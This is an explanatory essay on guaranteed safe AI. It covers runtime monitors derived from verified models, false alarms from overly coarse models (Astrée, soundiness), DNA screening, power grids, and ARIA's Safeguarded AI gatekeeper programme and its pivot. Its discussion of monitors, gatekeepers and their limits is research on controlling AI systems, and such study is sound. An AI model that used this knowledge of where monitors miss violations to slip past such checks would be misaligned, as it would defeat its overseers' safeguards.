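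*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives a monitor from a verified model and proves the monitor correct. The monitor compares successive measurements and checks whether the model allows the change between them. For the heated tank, the model allows the water to warm by 1.2 degrees in a minute with the heater on. A rise of 3 degrees would be a violation if the thermometer were exact. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), one part of the monitor checks that no obstacle moves faster than the proof assumes.

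If the model allows a wide range of behaviour, few observations contradict it and the monitor rarely raises an alarm, but the proof already covers the behaviour that the monitor does not flag.

#### Errors detected too late

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, distinguish two kinds of violation. If the controller chooses a command that the model doesn't allow, the monitor can replace it before it takes effect. If the physical world departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only afterwards, from the results. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can restore safety if it acts from the state before the departure, but a real system has already left that state by the time the monitor detects the problem.

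Suppose a proof assumes that pedestrians move at up to 2.5 metres a second, but a child 1.5 metres from the car's path starts running towards it at 5 metres a second. The child reaches the path in 0.3 seconds. Even if the monitor detects the broken assumption immediately, a car that takes 0.5 seconds to react won't have started braking by then.

Slow errors can also go undetected if they are smaller than the measurement error. In the earlier example, sunlight that the model leaves out warms the tank's water from 48 to 50 °C in 20 minutes. In the model, the water stays below 48.5 °C and the thermometer may read up to 2 degrees too high, so any reading below 50.5 °C is allowed. If the real thermometer is exact, the monitor raises the alarm only after 25 minutes.

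A more accurate thermometer would give an earlier warning, but a monitor can detect a change in an unmeasured quantity only if that change affects a measured one. For example, if a factory's sensors record only temperature and pressure, a leak of an odourless gas may change neither.

An alarm also casts doubt on the fallback, because the proof that the fallback is safe may rest on the same false statement. A plan to brake that assumes a dry road, for instance, is little help if the monitor has just detected ice. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup system therefore has a more limited specification and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions.

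### The dispute over monitoring

Zac Hatfield-Dodds sees the need for monitors as a weakness of the whole approach. In a reply to Ammann, he called run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". His underlying objection, made in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is that after proving something relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather study the threats directly.

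Monitoring is useful because the guarantee is conditional. The verifier proves that the system is safe if the model covers the real world, and the monitor checks for evidence that the model does not. Dalrymple and colleagues never claimed that the guarantee was unconditional, and they recommended monitoring in the same paper that introduced guaranteed safe AI.

This settles the logical point, but Hatfield-Dodds is right that the word "guarantee" can mislead. One commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI agreed that the name is a misnomer if the proof is only one of several layers of protection. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model leaves out something harmful, and the monitor and fallback prevent the harm in 9 such cases out of 10. The remaining risk is 1 in 1,000, even if the proven probability of harm in the model is one in a million. Engineers have to estimate both the 1 in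 100 and the 9 in 10 from tests and experience, because the proof doesn't establish either figure.

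## When a model becomes too coarse to be useful

Monitors and fallbacks matter only after the verifier has approved a plan. If the model is too conservative, the verifier rejects every plan, including the safe ones, and the AI system never acts.

Let p be the true probability that a policy causes harm, U the upper bound that the verifier proves, and T the tolerance. If the model has coverage and the verifier is sound, p is at most U. That leaves three cases:

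| Case | Verifier's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| U ≤ T | Approves | The policy is safe enough |
| p > T | Rejects | The policy is unsafe |
| p ≤ T < U | Rejects | The policy is safe enough, but the model is too coarse to show it |

A model can be too coarse even when its bound is informative. If the tolerance is one in a thousand and the proved bound is two in a thousand, the verifier has to reject the policy.

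A model can be too coarse to verify one policy and still be good enough for the task. In the version of the heated tank where the thermometer may be wrong by 10 degrees, the verifier rejects the controller that switches at 45 °C because the water in the model can reach 56.5 °C. It would approve a controller that switches at 38 °C, since the water would then stay below 49.5 °C. That controller is good enough if the task is only to stop the tank from freezing. But the real thermometer is right to within 2 degrees, so the real water would never get past 41.5 °C, which is too cold if the task is to keep it above 43 °C. The verifier would reject any switching point high enough for that task.

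A model is too coarse for a task if the verifier rejects every policy that performs the task, even though at least one of them is safe. For example, if the model allows a pedestrian to be anywhere in the circle of positions they could reach, the verifier can reject every policy for driving past at normal speed, including safe ones. If every policy that performs the task is unsafe, the rejections don't show that the model is too coarse. The definition considers only policies that perform the task because a policy that does nothing usually passes.

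U alone doesn't show whether a rejected policy is unsafe, but a lower bound on the probability of harm sometimes does. For the robot that might collide, skid or park, the model's bounds on the probability of harm were 0.03 and 0.11. With a tolerance of 0.02, the robot is unsafe even in the best case, so a more precise model couldn't make it acceptable. With a tolerance of 0.05, the robot could be safe or unsafe.

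An engineer can then refine the model and see whether U falls, or run trials. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 trials without harm would suggest that p is below 0.001. That result is a good reason to build a more detailed model, but not to overrule the verifier, because overruling it would mean relying on a test instead of a proof.

### Tolerance, dimension and computing budget

Suppose an engineer divides the range of each state variable into k intervals, and the verifier proves the bound

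U = 0.0001 + 0.018/k

The first term is the true probability of harm, and the second is the error that the grid adds. With a tolerance of 0.001, k must be at least 20. The number of cells is k multiplied by itself once for each variable:

| Tolerance | Intervals per variable | Cells, 3 variables | Cells, 6 variables | Cells, 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 8,000 | 64 million | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
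| 0.0002 | 180 | 5.8 million | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

A computer that updates a billion cells a second would need 0.06 seconds per time step for 64 million cells. For 4 × 10¹⁵ cells, it would need 47 days per step, or 26 years for a 200-step horizon. Storing one number per cell would take about 33 petabytes.

The engineer can also start from the computing budget. With a billion cells, the best bound is about 0.0001 for three variables, 0.0007 for six and 0.0037 for twelve. This budget is enough to meet a tolerance of 0.001 with three or six variables but not with twelve, and a tolerance of 0.01 in all three cases. Whether a model is too coarse therefore depends on the tolerance, the number of variables and the computing budget together.

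More computing power helps little when there are many variables. In the twelve-variable case, increasing the number of cells from a billion to a trillion would allow ten intervals per variable instead of five, but the bound would still be 0.0019. A better method can help much more. If the error fell as 0.018/k² instead of 0.018/k, five intervals per variable would be enough, and the twelve-variable model would need only 244 million cells.

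Some errors don't shrink as the grid gets finer. The bound for the worn valve, for example, was too high because the model let the wear change between filling and draining, and dividing the water level into smaller intervals wouldn't change that. Such an error raises the first term in the formula. If that term were 0.002, no value of k would meet a tolerance of 0.001, and the engineer would have to change the structure of the model.

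### False alarms in flight-control software

Program analysts have dealt with overly coarse models for decades. Their specifications, such as "the program never divides by zero", often have a tolerance of zero. The analyser raises an alarm for every operation it can't prove safe, and a person has to check each alarm. A few false alarms are a nuisance, but an overly coarse model can produce thousands, which makes the tool useless.

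*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot et al., 2003) describes the development of Astrée, an analyser for the C programs that control aircraft. Its developers started with a general-purpose analyser that raised about 1,200 false alarms on a program of 132,000 lines. Specialising it for this kind of program reduced the number to 11, and to 3 for some versions of the program. If each alarm takes an hour to check, going from 1,200 alarms to 11 reduces the work from 30 weeks to a day and a half.

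They didn't get there by making the whole model more detailed. They looked at what caused the alarms and added kinds of summary that suited the habits of flight-control programmers. Three of these habits are easy to describe:

- *Counters.* A program may add 1 to a counter in every cycle. Widening raises the upper bound to infinity, so the analyser warns that the counter could overflow. Astrée compares the counter with a clock. If the program runs 100 cycles a second for at most ten hours, the counter can't exceed 3.6 million, and a 32-bit number has room for about 2 billion.
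- *Flags.* A program may record whether x is 0 in a true-or-false variable, and later check that variable before it divides by x. An analyser that keeps a separate range for each variable loses the connection and warns of a division by zero. Astrée can store one set of ranges for when the flag is true and another for when it is false.
- *Filters.* Programs smooth noisy sensor readings by combining each new reading with earlier outputs, and ranges handle this badly.

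Suppose a filter starts at 0 and calculates

new output = 1.5 × last output − 0.7 × the output before that + reading

where the reading is between −1 and 1. If both earlier outputs are between −R and R, range arithmetic allows the new one to be as large as 2.2R + 1. The range more than doubles every cycle, although the real output never exceeds about 9.3.

Astrée instead encloses each pair of successive outputs in an ellipse. Let x be the latest output and y the one before it. The ellipse x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y² ≤ 37.5 contains the starting point, and every later pair stays inside it, whatever the readings are, so the output can't exceed 13.9. This bound is about 50% above the true maximum, but the proof still succeeds if the rest of the program can handle any value up to 100.

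By November 2003, Astrée had proved the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 free of run-time errors, with no false alarms. The analysis took about 80 minutes on an ordinary computer. The proof establishes that the program never overflows or divides by zero, but it does not establish that the aircraft flies safely.

Astrée could be this precise because the programs are so similar. Each repeats the same loop, uses no recursion and allocates no extra memory while running. Astrée may raise far more alarms on other kinds of software.

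### What remains of "soundiness"

Most programmers don't accept such restrictions. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by Benjamin Livshits and others, is about analysing ordinary software. It calls an analysis "soundy" if it covers most of a programming language soundly but deliberately leaves out certain features that are hard to analyse. Besides JavaScript's "eval", these include reflection in Java, which lets a program work out the name of a procedure while running and then call it. The manifesto asks tool builders to state which features they leave out and how much this matters, but doesn't ask them to stop leaving features out.

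The divide between the two kinds of tool still exists, and in some ways has widened. The German company AbsInt has sold Astrée since 2009 and has extended it to C++ and to concurrent programs. Meanwhile, some developers of bug finders no longer aim for coverage at all. In 2019, Peter O'Hearn published *Incorrectness Logic*, a theory for proving that an error can occur. Meta's tool Pulse applies these ideas to find bugs in large programs. It underapproximates, so it may miss errors, but it aims to report only real ones. Astrée was never a counterexample to the manifesto's claim that practical tools leave out some behaviour, because that claim was about whole programs in general-purpose languages.

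A conservative model of a busy street has to allow for almost anything, as does an analysis of a program that calls "eval". Flight-control code is easier to analyze because its programmers restrict what it can do, and engineers can sometimes restrict a physical environment in the same way. If a company fences people out of the part of a warehouse where robots work, it needs evidence that the fence works instead of a model of pedestrians there.

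The manifesto's advice is also useful for world models, although a soundy world model can't support a safety proof. If engineers leave out an effect because they can't bound it, they should at least name it so that someone can watch for it.

### Screening DNA by cell entry

Ammann's check compares viral proteins with the proteins on human cells. It allows false alarms by design, and she concedes that it would reject some helpful gene therapies.

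Many gene therapies use a modified virus to carry a working gene into the patient's cells, and they don't work if the virus can't enter those cells. For companies that make these therapies, the check is therefore too coarse for the whole task. The specification is at fault because it treats entry as harm. A better model of proteins wouldn't help, since these viruses really do enter human cells.

The check might work well for someone who wants to make an enzyme for washing powder, but only if the model of how proteins bind is very precise. Suppose a harmless virus makes 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of protein on their surface. The verifier has to clear 30,000 pairs. If the model wrongly flags one pair in 10,000, and the errors are independent, only about 5% of such viruses pass. For half of them to pass, the model could wrongly flag only about one pair in 43,000.

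The check also has to cover the harms that matter. A virus has to enter a person's cells to infect them, so entry is a reasonable thing to check for viruses that infect people. But a check that only compares viral proteins with cell-surface proteins misses one way that dengue viruses can enter some immune cells. The patient's own antibodies can help the virus get in by attaching to it at one end and to the cell at the other.

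Many other harms don't depend on a virus entering a human cell. Cholera bacteria stay in the gut and release a toxin. Some snake venoms contain proteins that clot blood by acting on other proteins dissolved in it. A gene for antibiotic resistance doesn't harm anyone by itself, but it can make an infection much harder to treat.

Extending the check to these harms would create more false alarms. Biologists routinely use antibiotic resistance genes to mark the cells they have modified, so a rule against such genes would stop much ordinary laboratory work. An exception for the standard marker genes would allow that work, but someone would have to show that the exception is safe.

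Ammann's full proposal is more flexible than a ban. She suggests building a collection of antibodies that neutralise the dangerous proteins, and refusing only sequences for which nobody can find an antibody. Hospitals could make the antibodies on the spot, and a monitoring system would look for dangerous sequences in the environment. She says this is too hard at present and counts on AI to make it possible.

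Her plan would let more useful sequences through, but it changes what must be proved. If the verifier approves a sequence because an antibody exists, safety depends on whether hospitals can make enough of it and whether patients get it in time. The behavior of factories, transport and people is much harder to bound than the contact between two proteins.

### The dispute over vacuous models

Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks that models of the real world will nearly always be too coarse. In his reply to Ammann, he called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible. He also accused supporters of guaranteed safe AI of inconsistency, because they use closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He described the approach as vaporware and said that he would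 love to see a demonstration project.

Ammann argued in her post that the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate, such as power grids, supply chains and research management. She thinks there are more such domains than people expect, and that one general workflow could produce many narrow applications. Securing infrastructure this way would also limit the damage that a hostile person or AI system could do.

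Astrée's proof for the A340 and the proof for the simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables are both useful sound overapproximations, so Hatfield-Dodds was wrong if he meant that none exist. But these proofs concern a program and a set of equations. He has a stronger case about the open world, where nobody has yet produced such a model for human behaviour or the biology of infection.

Ammann's reply about infrastructure only partly answers his complaint about feasibility and importance. A verified power grid is harder for anyone to attack, but it does not stop an AI system from manipulating people or helping someone design a pathogen.

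*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) takes a position close to Ammann's. It advises researchers to verify the components that can be specified explicitly and combine the results into an argument about the whole system, rather than treat verifying large AI models as a single problem.

#### Power grids as a test case

Power grids support Ammann's side in one respect, because crude models are already useful there. When a power station fails, the grid's frequency falls at a rate that initially depends on the power lost and the energy stored in the remaining spinning machines. If these machines store 200 gigawatt-seconds and a 50-hertz grid loses 1 gigawatt, the average frequency initially falls by 50 × 1/(2 × 200) = 0.125 hertz a second. An engineer can calculate this without knowing what any particular household is doing. Grid operators also plan for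 the worst case by keeping enough reserve to survive the loss of any single large source of power, regardless of how likely that loss is.

The same practice shows how a cautious model can lack coverage. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England. A wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output almost at once, and many small generators disconnected. The combined loss exceeded the operator's reserve, and about a million customers lost electricity.

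Other properties of a power grid need far more detail. Proving that no line overheats requires modeling how the power divides among the lines. Proving that the generators stay in step requires tracking at least two variables for each generator. With 100 generators and 20 intervals per variable, the model would have 20²⁰⁰ cells, or about 10²⁶⁰. An engineer would have to use contracts, certificates or some other method that avoids listing the states. It is an open question whether these methods can give a bound below a realistic tolerance for a whole national grid.

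### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

When Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration, the British research agency ARIA had already set up a programme, Safeguarded AI, to provide such demonstrations. ARIA said the programme aimed to develop quantitative guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. The plan in ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular application, such as balancing a power grid or planning clinical trials. ARIA hoped that successful examples would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

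Conservative models were central to the plan. ARIA asked its theory teams for a mathematical language in which people could model a wide range of domains and "soundly over approximate" them. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for ten application teams to try out the method in practice, and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million about a year later. Nine teams were taking part in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed.

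#### The change of course

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple, who was then directing it, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each new frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, and he now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities he had wanted to fund. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team for the £18 million.

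ARIA later dropped the second phase of the applications as well, although the projects from the first phase continue to their planned end. The agency had wanted to show companies a much less risky way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. It had based that plan on the assumption that the most dangerous AI systems might not become openly available, which it concluded had turned out to be false.

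Ammann took over as director and published a new thesis for the programme in May 2026. In it, ARIA gives up on quick international agreement about gatekeepers and aims to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million goes to tools that help AI agents write and check formal proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA sees an urgent need. ARIA is also encouraged by HACMS, an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. Proofs take far more work as systems get larger, which has been the main obstacle, but ARIA hopes that AI can now do most of that work.

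ARIA did not say it changed course because the models were too coarse, so the change doesn't show that Hatfield-Dodds was right. But ARIA cancelled the phase that would have most directly tested his claim on physical systems.

Cybersecurity is a much easier test of world models because the system is mostly software, and engineers can describe exactly what each instruction does. The harder assumptions concern the attacker and the hardware. In its current call for proposals, ARIA requires teams to state their assumptions about attackers, and a separate team then tries to break each verified system.

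Two passages in the new thesis also bear on the dispute. In one, ARIA concedes that it may not be practical to find an explicit formula proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and proposes training a second neural network as a certificate instead. In the other, it suggests that models of the climate, epidemics and the economy may need to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model doesn't contradict itself, but it can leave out something harmful. So for these domains ARIA is aiming for models that people can inspect and question, rather than AI systems that act on their own with a certificate of safety.

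#### Results so far

The application projects have reported useful work, but it doesn't yet settle the dispute. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes one project, which concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that will connect to Britain's grid. Their owners could earn money by letting an AI system shift when they use power. The researchers chose a method in which many AI agents learn to coordinate, and they note that its lack of safety guarantees keeps the industry from adopting it.

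The project lists two main results. One is a way to train many devices to work together while accounting for uncertainty and the network's limits. The other shows that data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency by quickly adjusting how much power their processors use. PSAL Oxford doesn't describe either as a proved upper bound on the probability of harm.

In another project, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of the processes they described. HASH, the company that leads this project and one of ARIA's research areas, is testing its tools with industrial partners. In May 2026 it wrote that it hoped to add probabilistic proofs of safety to its platform.

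The cybersecurity projects are more recent. ARIA published its call in May 2026, and **From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone** describes a plan to give £20 million to teams that work in eight-week sprints. ARIA has since chosen eight projects and given them £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

### What would decide the dispute

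A convincing demonstration would have to meet both conditions in the definition of coarseness, with a proved bound below the tolerance and an approved policy that does the job. Meeting only one would be easy. An AI system can avoid overloading the grid with a battery by never switching the battery on, and a project can always get the bound below its tolerance by choosing the tolerance after seeing the bound.

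Suppose a team wants an AI system to control a city's batteries and heat pumps. Before starting, the team and the grid operator agree that the chance of overloading a line must be below one in 10,000 a year. They also agree on how much money the system must save compared with the operator's present method. The team then checks whether the verifier approves a policy that saves this much.

Trials couldn't confirm the bound, because by the 3/n rule they would need about 30,000 years of operation without an overload. Evidence for coverage would have to come from engineers outside the team searching the grid's records and equipment for anything the model doesn't allow. The 2019 power cut would be a good place to start, because it involved two large failures at once, and any model that rules that out would fail the check.

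If several capable teams tried this and their bounds stayed above the tolerance whatever methods and computers they used, Hatfield-Dodds's view would look right even for Ammann's best examples. If a team succeeded and its model survived the search, Ammann would be right about power grids, though the models of people and of biology would still be missing. ARIA might still fund such a test, since it is considering extensions for a few of the first application projects and hasn't decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027.
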